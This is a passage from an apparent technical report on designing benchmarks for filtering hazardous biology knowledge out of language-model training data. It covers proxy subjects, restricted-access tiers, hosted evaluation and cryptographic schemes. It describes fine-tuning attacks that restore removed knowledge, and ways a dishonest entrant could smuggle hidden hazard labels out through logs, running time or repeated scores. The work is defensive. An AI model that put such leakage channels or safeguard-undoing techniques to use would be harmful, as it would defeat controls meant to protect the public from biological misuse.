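The strong filter looks better on the full test, but the weak filter looks better by only seven questions on the robust version. In their main results, O'Brien and colleagues give 35.37% for the strong filter on the same 868 questions, which is six more correct answers than in this comparison. The test cannot show which filter is better, so a benchmark should report them as tied.

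The robust version probably discards some good questions too. The strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on the 405 questions left out, but by less than 9 on the 868 kept. If the models had answered the 405 by test-taking tricks alone, removing biology text from their training should have made little difference. The models may have used knowledge of biology to recognise the one true statement among four without seeing the question, as a person who knows biology sometimes can. An organiser could report both sets of scores and be suspicious of a filter that does well on only one.

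A filter could also lower scores by removing exam-style text, which would give the model less practice with the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by further training a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that they had screened with their blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the robust version, so lack of practice does not explain the gap between them.

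WMDP's biology questions no longer separate the best models. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on them in 2024, but 64.7% on chemistry and 55.3% on cybersecurity. Ho and Berg's 2025 review for Epoch AI found that AI systems clearly exceeded human experts and were approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk, with the Virology Capabilities Test as an exception. These high scores matter less for a filtering benchmark, where researchers train much smaller models from scratch. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 43% on the robust version of WMDP's biology questions, far from the ceiling. A frontier model trained on filtered data could also still show a large drop.

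A more serious limit for a low-budget contest is that very small models score no better than chance even without filtering.

### Filtering a harmless subject

Organisers of contests with small models can instead ask entrants to filter out a harmless subject that is common enough for a small model to learn. They can then publish the labels, the removed documents and the test. Li and colleagues offer three such tasks for unlearning, in which entrants remove a model's knowledge of economics, law or physics while keeping its knowledge of the other subjects in a general exam. Each task comes with a set of texts to unlearn, taken from openly licensed textbooks.

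Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closely related subject to keep. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They mainly asked whether a filter should remove whole documents or only the medical tokens within them.

The researchers labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Another model described each feature in words, and the researchers marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, then trained a small classifier on the results to label the whole corpus.

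Removing tokens worked much better than removing documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The document-filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to chance, with no noticeable loss in subjects unrelated to biology. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology.

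Rathi and Radford could also print passages with the medical words highlighted, so readers could judge the labels themselves. If the subject had been biological weapons, the highlighting would have shown an attacker which phrases to look for.

A harmless subject also lets researchers make deliberate labelling mistakes and measure the effect. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They made the Spanish versions by machine translation, so they knew the correct label for every story and could hide any share of the labels.

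Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small group of parameters for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as Spanish can change only those parameters, and the researchers set them to zero after training. Unlabelled Spanish text can change any parameter, but it mainly changes the reserved ones. When the researchers hid the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, the model learned about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. A filter with the same missing labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. However, the method made the model slightly worse at English than filtering did.

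In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared gradient masking with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general ability, gradient masking left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did, but it used about 5% more compute. It had little or no advantage over the filters against a fine-tuning attack. The attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to undo gradient masking or the broad filter, 85 million for the narrow filter and 13 million for RMU.

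Gradient masking changes how the model is trained, so a filtering benchmark with a fixed training recipe could not accept it as an entry. But the organiser could borrow the idea of hiding labels. Withholding a known share of the labels from entrants would show which filters still work when experts have overlooked some hazardous documents.

Using a harmless subject also lets other researchers repeat an experiment. *DETER* used the same subject and web corpus as Rathi and Radford to compare document and token filtering at about 1 billion parameters. An attacker needed 2.2 times as many tokens of medical text to undo token filtering as to undo document filtering. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of almost nine at 1.8 billion parameters. Both studies favour token filtering but differ greatly on how much it helps, and model size may explain some of the difference.

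### What a harmless subject cannot show

Results from a harmless subject are a poor guide to how long a real filter would resist attack. The narrow Wikipedia filter lasted for 85 million tokens of further training, but the document filter in *DETER* lasted for only about 100,000, and the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models were still behind after about 300 million. These experiments also differ in model size and in how they measure recovery, but an organiser still cannot apply a figure from medicine to weapons.

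Medicine is also unusually easy to label. General-purpose language models contain a lot of medical knowledge, and Rathi and Radford's labelling models were far more capable than the models they trained. Rathi and Radford warn that in more difficult subjects, a small model's features may not be varied enough to label tokens accurately. The boundary of hazardous knowledge is also less obvious. Most people can tell a medical article from one about plants, but it may take a specialist to tell a dangerous virology paper from a useful one.

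The proxy subjects are also too common. *DETER* removed 20% of its corpus, and biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, which Shilov and colleagues say is probably higher than the real frequency of hazardous material. A method that reliably finds a large subject may do worse at finding a few rare documents.

Finally, most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text or answers exam questions. They cannot show whether filtering would stop a person from carrying out a dangerous task. *DETER* does not claim that its results extend to truly hazardous capabilities.

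A harmless subject is best for choosing between filtering methods, such as token and document filtering. An organiser could run a public contest on that subject, then apply the best methods to a proxy in the hazardous field.

### Checking a proxy against a private test

The organiser can check whether the proxy ranks filters correctly by giving the same trained models a small private test of more hazardous questions. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), measures how well the two rankings agree. If no two filters have the same score on either test, the formula is

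τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

- n is the number of filters, so n(n − 1) / 2 is the number of pairs.
- C is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order.
- D is the number of pairs that the two tests put in opposite orders.

τ is 1 when the two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The scores below are invented. Lower scores are better because the filters are supposed to remove the knowledge.

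| Filter | Public proxy | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 29% |
| B | 30% | 27% |
| C | 33% | 34% |
| D | 36% | 33% |
| E | 40% | 41% |
| F | 46% | 45% |

Six filters make 15 pairs. The two tests rank A and B in opposite orders, as they do C and D, and rank the other 13 pairs the same way, so τ = (13 − 2) / 15 = 0.73. Six filters can be ranked in 720 ways, and only 20 of these match the public ranking at least this closely. If the two tests were unrelated, the organiser would see such a result only 2.8% of the time. With three reversed pairs, τ would be 0.60 and the chance would rise to 6.8%. An organiser with six filters should accept at most two reversals.

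If the private test has 122 questions, its margin of error is about 8 points, so reversals with gaps of one or two points could easily be luck and are not good evidence against the proxy. The organiser also should not declare A the winner over B, even though τ is high.

Suppose A's maker had tuned it to the public questions, and it scored 43% on the private test instead of 29%. A would then do worse than B, C, D and E there. Five pairs would be reversed, and τ would fall to 0.33, which unrelated tests would reach or exceed 23% of the time. A check before the contest could miss this problem because entrants would not yet have had a reason to tune their filters to the proxy, so the organiser should repeat the check on the final entries.

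τ compares only the order of the scores, so a high τ is not enough. If every private score were 30 points higher, τ would still be 0.73, but even the best filter would have left most of the hazardous knowledge in the model. The organiser also needs the unfiltered model's private score, because a filter can't be shown to remove knowledge that the model wouldn't have learned even without the filter.

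An organiser could reasonably rely on the proxy to rank filters if three conditions hold. With six filters, the final entries should give a τ of at least 0.73 and no reversal larger than the margin of error. The unfiltered model should score well above chance on the private test. The filters that bring the proxy score close to chance should do the same for the private score. Meeting these conditions would justify using the proxy only for models of about the same size and in the same field.

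The check is cheap because the organiser has to train the models for the benchmark anyway. WMDP cost roughly $55 per question, so 122 questions would cost about $7,000 at the same rate, although questions that are more hazardous would probably cost more. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many questions, which would cost about $27,000. An organiser working on biology might avoid the cost of writing questions by asking Li and colleagues to run the models on their 122 withheld questions. The organiser could then publish τ and the margin of error without publishing any of the private questions.

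## Restricting parts of the benchmark to vetted researchers

Proxy knowledge lets an organiser run most of a contest in public, but entrants may still need a few materials that the public should not have, such as hazard labels for a real weapons subject. A restricted-access track gives these materials only to researchers the organiser has vetted. In the invented example of the hazard labels, sharing them with vetted researchers worked better than publishing them or keeping them secret, but the example assumed that a working access system existed. The US government once tried to share dangerous research only with vetted people, but it had no working system for doing so.

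### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In autumn 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review two unpublished papers. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, which often stand in for people in influenza research. The board advised publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government promised secure access to those details for people with a legitimate need in a December 2011 press statement, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

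According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals' editors would consider the cuts only if the relevant researchers could still get the full results. No system for this existed, although John Steinbruner of the University of Maryland had seen the need for one about five years earlier, as Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports.

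In February 2012, 22 participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva agreed that redacting the bird flu papers was not a viable option. They saw no quick way to get the removed details to groups in many countries and still keep them confidential. Some added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts because the methods were not new. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that the restriction had also created a legal problem, since export controls exempt basic research only while researchers share it freely.

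When the board met again in late March, officials told it that they had not yet identified a mechanism for selective sharing but were still looking, according to the board's own report. But Michael Imperiale, a board member, told reporters that officials had called it impossible. Either way, the practical choice was to publish everything or nothing. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. Both had appeared in full by the end of June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

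The missing system was only one of the majority's reasons. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the majority also thought the revised papers would not immediately help an attacker and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. But the six dissenters agreed with the majority that a way to share sensitive findings selectively was critically needed.

A benchmark organiser has an easier task because they can choose the entrants and the start date, and no epidemic threatens in the meantime. But the access system has to work before the contest opens, or the organiser may face the same choice as the board.

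### Sorting data by danger

The organiser first has to decide what to restrict. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes a scheme meant for biological data that could train models such as Evo 2. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes five biosecurity data levels.

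| Level | What falls in it | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | Managed access, logs, download limits |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity, hardware keys |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, controlled workspace |
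| 4 | Data on variants with such traits enhanced, for families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, controlled workspace |

The restrictions would cover only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity expert writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argues that trying to withdraw data that is already public would probably be futile and could harm research. An organiser can still control hazard labels, which are new even when the documents they describe are old.

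Support for the exact levels is narrower than Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) suggests. The article reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues write only that the group endorsed data controls. Yassif, who signed the group's statement, describes it as a call for a wide range of technical and policy measures.

The levels also assume that data about what viruses do is more dangerous than sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this but say it is untested, and some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. They ask for experiments that include or exclude particular datasets and measure the effect on a model's abilities, which a filtering benchmark could provide.

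*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a sympathetic critic at the University of Virginia, raises an objection to the *Science* proposal. Researchers shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using related data before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. The proposal would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to lift them before anyone knew how serious COVID-19 was. This is a strong objection to restricting new virus data, but a much weaker one to restricting a benchmark's labels, because doctors and vaccine makers could still read every underlying paper.

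### Deciding who qualifies

NTI's framework sorts users as well as materials. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, drew it up after interviewing developers, funders and other experts. They place each tool at one of four risk levels:

- At level 1, anyone may download the whole tool.
- At level 2, the user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group.
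- At level 3, the developer also confirms the user's identity, for instance by video call or government document, and checks that the user belongs to the scientific community and has a reason for access.
- At level 4, the user needs a specific project, which the developer confirms through funding documents or a colleague at the same institution.

If the developer keeps the tool on a server and users can only send it requests, the checks drop by one level, because the host can watch for unusual use and cut it off. For example, a level 3 tool then needs only level 2 checks.

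An organiser could adapt both schemes to a filtering benchmark as follows.

| Tier | Materials | Who qualifies | Form of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Corpus pool, training recipe, proxy test, overall scores | Anyone | Download |
| Registered | One crude filter and its keep-list | People with a confirmed identity and affiliation | Download after signing terms |
| Vetted | Hazard labels, accurate keep-lists, good hazard classifiers | Researchers with a confirmed reason for access | Controlled workspace |
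| Project | Forget corpus, private test questions | Researchers with a specific approved project | Controlled workspace, with the text hidden where possible |

Each item should be restricted at least as tightly as anything that someone could compute from it. An accurate keep-list should therefore have the same restrictions as the labels, because it reveals what was removed. The organiser could also share the private test with only a few organisations, as SecureBio has done with the Virology Capabilities Test.

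Parts of this procedure are already in use. GISAID, a database of pathogen sequences, requires users to have an institutional email address and agree to its terms, according to Carter and Butchello. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS have announced tiered access to data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA order screening. This is a close precedent for a benchmark because the materials could help someone evade screening, but other researchers need them to improve it. Yassif says NTI also plans a platform to demonstrate managed access.

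### From application to revocation

For the two upper tiers, the procedure could run like this:

1. The applicant describes the project, lists the materials it needs and names everyone who will use them.
2. A reviewer confirms each person's identity and affiliation, then asks someone else at the institution whether the project is real.
3. Each user signs terms that forbid sharing and state what happens after a breach.
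4. The organiser opens a separate account for each user, with access only to the materials that the project needs.
5. The system records every file that a user opens and every job that a user runs, and alerts the organiser to unusual activity.
6. The organiser closes the account when the project ends, when the user changes jobs or when someone breaks the terms.

The vetting focuses on the person rather than the request, because an honest entrant and an attacker would both ask for the most accurate labels. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) make a similar argument about AI tools for protein design. They consider filters on requests and outputs unsuited to biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do, and they propose customer checks modelled on anti-money-laundering rules.

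Steps 4 to 6 achieve little if the user can download the files. Once a user ticks the box on a click-through form and receives a copy, the organiser cannot see who else reads it. Closing the account stops only later downloads. Carter and Butchello suggest requiring a signature for riskier tools, which probably makes people take the terms more seriously but doesn't make the files harder to forward.

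In a controlled workspace, researchers run their code where the data is held, and only checked results leave. Bloomfield and colleagues point to OpenSAFELY, which handles health records in England, and to a US workspace for COVID-19 records. They recommend isolated machines, no incoming internet connection, control over which software users install, and a person who inspects results before release.

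Information can leak in two ways even when users cannot copy files. A user can memorise or photograph the titles of twenty papers, so a workspace protects a corpus of thousands of documents much better than a short list. The organiser can reduce this risk by letting users' code read the documents without displaying them. A user could also train a classifier on the labels, export it as a research result and run it on the public pool to recreate most of the labels. Trained classifiers therefore have to stay in the workspace, just as Bloomfield and colleagues would bar users from exporting models trained on highly hazardous data. Entrants who need no access to the data can send their code to the organiser.

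Existing workspaces were not designed for training large AI models. This matters less for a filtering benchmark, because filtering needs far less computation than training. Entrants could develop their filters in a modest workspace, and the organiser could train the models elsewhere.

### The chance of a leak

Anyone who holds a copy might lose it, sell it or have it stolen. If each of n holders has a chance p of leaking the material in a given year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in t years is

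1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If 200 people hold the restricted part of the benchmark and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak in the first year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Two hundred holders is a plausible number, since 40 teams of five would reach it.

The table compares smaller numbers of researchers and a workspace that is assumed to cut each person's chance of leaking to 0.05%. The last column uses the earlier example of the invented hazard labels, for which R was 24 expected deaths over ten years with open publication and zero with secrecy. Restriction removes nine tenths of the added harm until the first leak and none afterward. The benefit stays at 70% throughout.

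| Arrangement | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years | R over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people with downloads | 63% | 99% | 28 |
| 20 people with downloads | 9.5% | 39% | 2 |
| 200 people in a workspace | 9.5% | 39% | 2 |
| 20 people in a workspace | 1.0% | 4.9% | −13 |

Letting 200 vetted researchers download the labels is worse than publishing them. The labels leak after about a year on average, so attackers have them for the remaining nine years, while honest researchers outside the track still can't use them. Only the small workspace for twenty people is better than keeping the labels secret. Twenty people would probably achieve less than 200, but the workspace would still be worthwhile if it kept more than about 26% of the benefit of open publication.

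These figures depend on guesses about how likely each person is to leak, and leaks are not independent. A single attack on a university's network might expose ten holders' copies at once. With leaks clustered like this, the chance of at least one leak would be lower than the formula gives for the same individual risks.

An intruder could also break into the workspace. If the chance of this is 2% a year, the total yearly risk with 20 users rises from 1.0% to 3.0%. The organiser would then gain more from securing the server than from turning away applicants.

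A leak is permanent, because the organiser can ask websites to delete a file but cannot find the private copies. Issuing new hazard labels would not help, because the leaked ones would still be accurate. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hiding a different mark in each user's copy, so that investigators can trace a leak to its source. Tracing would identify the leaker only after the damage was done, but the threat of it may deter some people. Current marks, however, do not reliably survive editing.

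### Fairness and other costs

Vetting favours people at established institutions. Carter and Butchello warn that asking for the usual evidence of legitimacy disadvantages newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. An independent researcher may have no institutional address and no colleague who can vouch for the project. Some scientists may also refuse to identify themselves because they fear funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign researchers may distrust a workspace run by the US government, and export rules may exclude others.

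Some of this is avoidable. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, wants clear, objective criteria set before anyone applies to use its planned AI system for pandemic preparedness, so that responsible users anywhere can qualify. A benchmark organiser could accept publications or a referee instead of an affiliation, and have a person review borderline cases. Carter and Butchello also argue that hosted access can reach more people than open release, because many researchers lack the computers or skills to run a downloaded model. A workspace with free computing time might therefore help a poorly funded team more than a public file would, but only if the organiser admits the team.

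Replication also becomes slower, because a researcher who doubts the winning filter's score has to apply for access and wait before checking it. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months, that scientists have called some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They recommend guaranteed response times and a clear route of appeal, which an organiser could write into the contest rules. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that data can meet the FAIR standard (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) under access controls. Even so, a sceptical reader could not rerun the result the same day. The organiser could partly make up for this by paying an independent team to reproduce the winning result before announcing it.

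An organiser who controls access and also enters the contest, or hopes to sell a filter, has a reason to refuse rivals and critics. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules enforced by a neutral body that is neither hostile to scientists nor their main funder. In a small contest, an outside panel could decide on applications and publish how many it refused, its reasons, and the applicants' countries. The panel has to last as long as the materials do, which is hard for an academic group whose staff change every few years. An organiser who cannot fund a panel for that long should probably run the contest on a harmless subject.

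Finally, labelling material as restricted shows people what is worth stealing. The organiser can limit this attention hazard by giving the tiers dull names and restricting broad categories, so that a document's tier reveals little about how dangerous it is. Settling the restrictions before describing the materials in public also helps. In the H5N1 case, months of argument made public which two experiments the board considered dangerous before either paper had appeared.

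## Running entries on the organiser's side

Entrants who need the hazard labels only for their code to learn from can send the code to the organiser, who runs it on the hidden material and returns a score. This is called evaluation as a service. Entrants never receive anything hazardous, so most need no vetting, but the organiser, or a host working for the organiser, takes on nearly all of the cost and responsibility.

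### Sending code to the data

The idea comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines. Researchers have compared their retrieval methods on shared document collections since the 1960s. Usually the organisers send out the documents and test queries, and participants return a file of results. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller and colleagues, 2015) lists the cases where this fails. The collection may be too large to send, change too quickly, or contain medical records or other material that the organisers cannot share. The alternative is to keep the data in one place and have participants send their programs there. MIREX, a yearly contest in music analysis, has done this since 2005 because copyright law prevents its organisers from distributing the recordings.

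The best-documented system is TIRA, which university researchers have used to run contests since 2012. Originally, each participant installed software on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on the organisers' servers. TIRA copied that machine into a closed environment with no internet access, ran it on the test data, saved the output and deleted the copy, so the software could not carry any files out. The current version accepts containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 71 teams used this version to submit 647 runs to two language-processing contests.

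Hanbury and colleagues found that one established contest lost no participants when it switched to TIRA. But participants in a medical imaging contest complained that they had lost control because they couldn't look at the data. Entrants to a filtering benchmark would have the same complaint, since a filter that works on practice documents may fail on an unusual web page the entrant never sees. The host can help by first running each entry on a harmless subject and returning the complete logs.

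### One entry from submission to score

The host should ask entrants for the code that trains their filters and run it with the labels on its own computers, so that neither the labels nor the finished filters leave them. Entrants who had the labels would not need to send any code. The pool is public, so they could run their filters on their own computers and send a keep-list, which takes up only 51 megabytes at one bit for each of the pool's 410 million documents.

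| Step | What stays hidden, and from whom | How it could escape |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant sends training code | The code, from rival entrants | The host's staff copy it |
| The code learns from the hazard labels | The labels, from the entrant | Logs, error messages, running time |
| The trained filter sorts the pool | The filter and keep-list, from everyone outside | The host returns or publishes either one |
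| The host trains a model by the fixed recipe | The model, from everyone outside | Theft, or return to the entrant |
| The host runs the capability tests | Questions and answers, from the entrant | Sample answers in a report |
| The host returns a few scores | Results for single questions, from everyone outside | Comparison of many submissions |

Logs are the easiest way for an entry to leak the hidden labels. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* learned from 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them hazardous. A dishonest entrant who knew which documents the host had labelled, and in what order, could compress all of those labels into about 23 kilobytes and print them disguised as diagnostic messages. The host should return no logs from any run on hidden labels and choose its error messages from a short fixed list.

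Even the running time can reveal information, because code can wait for a chosen number of seconds before it stops. If the code may run for ten hours and the host reports the time to the second, one run can reveal up to 15 bits (log₂ 36,000), enough to answer 15 yes-or-no questions. The host can prevent this by reporting only whether the code finished within the limit.

Hanbury and colleagues also warn that organisers have to run software they do not trust. Malicious code might break out of its container and search the host's network, so organisers should keep the capability tests on machines that never run entrants' code.

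Returning the trained model to the entrant would be the most serious mistake, because an attacker could submit a filter that keeps every document and receive a model trained on all the hazardous text, at the host's expense. To show honest entrants how well their filtered models resist further training, the host can run a standard fine-tuning attack on every model and return the resulting score.

### How much a score reveals

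Suppose the hidden test has 868 four-option questions, as many as the robust version of WMDP's biology test. A model can get anywhere from 0 to 868 of them right, which gives 869 possible results, so its score carries at most

log₂ 869 ≈ 9.8 bits

Each answer is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so the answer key holds 868 × 2 = 1,736 bits. Even if every score carried the maximum possible information, an entrant would need at least 178 scores to reconstruct the key. Real scores carry less information. If all entries score between 25% and 45%, only about 174 results are possible, so each score carries at most about 7.4 bits.

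In an ordinary contest, an entrant can work out the answer key by changing one submitted answer at a time and checking whether the score rises. In a filtering benchmark, each attempt would take another training run, because an entrant can influence the answers only by changing what the model trains on. A full run costs about $47,000, so 178 runs would cost over $8 million. The entrant would then have only the answer letters, which are useless without the questions.

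However, a few bits can matter if the entrant chooses what to test. An entrant could submit a filter that removes only one research topic. If the score drops sharply, the test probably covers that topic, which the organiser may have wanted to hide. The drop would have to be fairly large, because a score of 35% on 868 questions has a margin of error of about three points. The organiser can also round scores to the nearest whole percentage point. This has little effect on honest entrants, because the rounding is much smaller than the margin of error.

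Repeated submissions also make the contest less accurate. Fröbe and colleagues note that every submission to a long-running leaderboard may leak information from the test. They relay advice to keep results and entry descriptions private while submissions are open, and TIRA lets organisers hide results for as long as necessary. Even if nobody cheats, luck can inflate the winning score. If the scores of 20 equally good filters differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the top scorer will look about three points better than it is. The host should limit each team to a few attempts and use fresh questions for the final ranking.

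### The winning filter as a classifier

The winner will want to publish the filter, and developers will want to use it. But the filter's parameters contain what it learned from the hidden labels, so publishing them would release an accurate hazard classifier that could closely reproduce the labels the host protected during the contest.

Releasing participants' software suits search engine contests but not a filtering benchmark, yet organisers are likely to do it because it is customary in the field. TIRA lets organisers export a finished contest with all of the participants' software so that others can rerun it. Hanbury and colleagues recommend that participants agree to release their software on the broadest possible terms, ideally as open source.

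Asking entrants for training code is a reasonable compromise, because the winner can publish the code without the trained parameters. Developers without labels to train their own filter would have to apply for the trained one through the restricted-access track.

The host of a filtering benchmark could also combine the entries, as with overlapping keep-lists, to get a list of hazardous text more accurate than the winning filter's. The organisers of the medical imaging contest did this kind of thing when they ran participants' programs on scans that no expert had labelled and combined the outputs to create new labels. The host could use the list to correct mistakes in its own labels, but should protect it at least as well as the labels and delete it when the contest ends.

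### What the training costs

O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,632 H100 chip-hours for one full training run of 3.14 × 10²² operations. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier for the filtering run, each training run would cost about $47,000. A contest with 30 entries and an unfiltered baseline would therefore cost about $1.45 million in training alone.

The real cost would probably be higher. A $476,000 compute contract covered all of the project's pretraining. The six main models, a baseline and five filter settings, took the equivalent of about 4.2 full runs because some shared the first 500 billion tokens of training. Dividing the contract by 4.2 gives about $114,000 per run. That figure is somewhat too high because the contract also paid for other models, but a host should also expect to pay for failed and preliminary runs.

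The host must also limit how much compute a filter may use, because a filter that runs a large language model over the whole pool could easily use more than the training run itself.

Smaller models take far less compute to train. The table scales down O'Brien and colleagues' figures for operations and chip speed. The smaller models train on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb.

| Parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours | Cost at $3 per hour |
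|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 billion | 5 | $16 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 83 | $250 |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 750 | $2,200 |
| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 15,632 | $47,000 |

Small models tend to use the chips less efficiently, so the first three cost estimates are somewhat low. Even at twice the price, though, the host could test almost a hundred filters on a 1-billion-parameter model for the cost of one full run.

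These savings are worthwhile only if filters rank in the same order on small models as on large ones, and the evidence for this is limited. In both studies that removed medical text, token filtering did better than document filtering, but they compared only this one pair of very different methods, at similar model sizes. Rarer subjects may be a further problem. Training on 20 billion tokens covers only 4% of a 500-billion-token pool, so a model may learn almost none of the hazardous knowledge even without a filter.

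*Deep Ignorance* can't settle the matter, because its larger models' scores hardly differed between filters either. Four combinations of its blocklist and strict two-stage filter scored between 29.90% and 30.97% on the proxy average, too close to rank them. A proper check would be to train a small and a large model with each of about six filters of widely different quality, then compare the two rankings.

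Until someone does this, the host could use small models only to eliminate the weakest entries. Entrants send training code, so the host can run it with labels for a harmless subject in the first round and with hazard labels in the final. Thirty small runs would cost about $7,500. Full runs for five finalists and the baseline would bring the total to about $289,000, a fifth of the cost of training everything at full size.

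### Hashed answer keys

Cryptography could remove some of the need to trust a host. The simplest proposal is the hashed answer key from *Hashmarks*.

To make guessing harder, the experts who write the test hash each answer together with its question, so an attacker cannot prepare one table of hashed answers and use it for every question. They also use a deliberately slow hash function, which can be set to take about a minute per guess on one processor core. The organiser never has to see the answers, because the experts answer one another's questions and send in only the hashes. The organiser then keeps the questions for which the experts' hashes match.

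Even at a minute per guess, an attacker could try all four options for 868 questions in 58 hours on a single core. Longer answers are harder to guess, but an attacker can use a language model to try the most likely ones first. If the right answer is among the model's top hundred guesses, the attacker finds it in under two hours. The scheme also requires an exact match, because changing one character produces a different hash. It therefore works for the name of a chemical but not for an explanation of why an experiment failed, which is the kind of answer most worth hiding. Nor does the scheme prevent developers from lying about their scores.

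A host who runs the test does not need to publish hashed answers, but can still use a hash to show that the test did not change. Before the contest, the host can publish one hash of the whole test combined with a long random number. Afterwards, the host shows the test and the number to an outside reviewer, who recomputes the hash and confirms that nobody altered the questions after seeing the entries.

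### Matching against a hidden list

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. They must check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but the list would help an attacker, and customers want to keep their orders secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) presents SecureDNA, a free system that screens orders of 30 or more base pairs (the letters of DNA). Its developers tested it on 67 million base pairs from providers in the United States, Europe and China.

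One standard technique for this kind of matching uses a secret number k, held by a key server, and a public function H. H turns any text into an element of a mathematical group in which raising to a power is easy but practically impossible to reverse.

1. The owner of the hazard list stores H(x)ᵏ for every hazardous item x.
2. A user who wants to check an item y picks a random number r and sends H(y)ʳ to the key server, which cannot tell what y is.
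3. The server raises this to the power k and returns H(y)ʳᵏ.
4. The user cancels r, which leaves H(y)ᵏ, and looks for that value in the stored list.

Someone who steals the stored list cannot test guesses offline, as they could with hashed answers, because every guess has to go through the key server. The server can count requests and refuse suspicious users.

The method is much less useful for filtering text. Someone who filters a corpus has to learn which documents to remove, so an attacker could submit the whole public pool and get back the hazardous documents. Limiting the number of requests would hinder honest developers most, as it would with a hazard classifier on a server. Matching also works best when the hazardous item appears in a predictable form, but the same laboratory method can be worded in many ways. A better use would be to check whether the pool contains any of the hidden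 test questions. The host could do this without showing the questions to whoever holds the pool, and there should be few matches to reveal.

SecureDNA also shows that a sound mathematical design is not enough. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) notes that the abstract cryptography has rigorous proofs, but the protocols in use lack detailed descriptions, formal models and precise security goals. A malicious customer can also avoid the system by using a company that does not screen or buying a DNA synthesiser for less than $50,000.

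### Secure hardware

Secure hardware is the option researchers have tried most with AI evaluations. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two parties who do not trust each other can use an enclave to test a secret model on secret questions.

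1. One party starts the enclave. The chip creates a new encryption key for its memory and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. The chip hashes all the software in the enclave and signs the result with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. Only then does it send its model or questions, in encrypted form.
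4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own code if the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. When both have agreed, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they chose.

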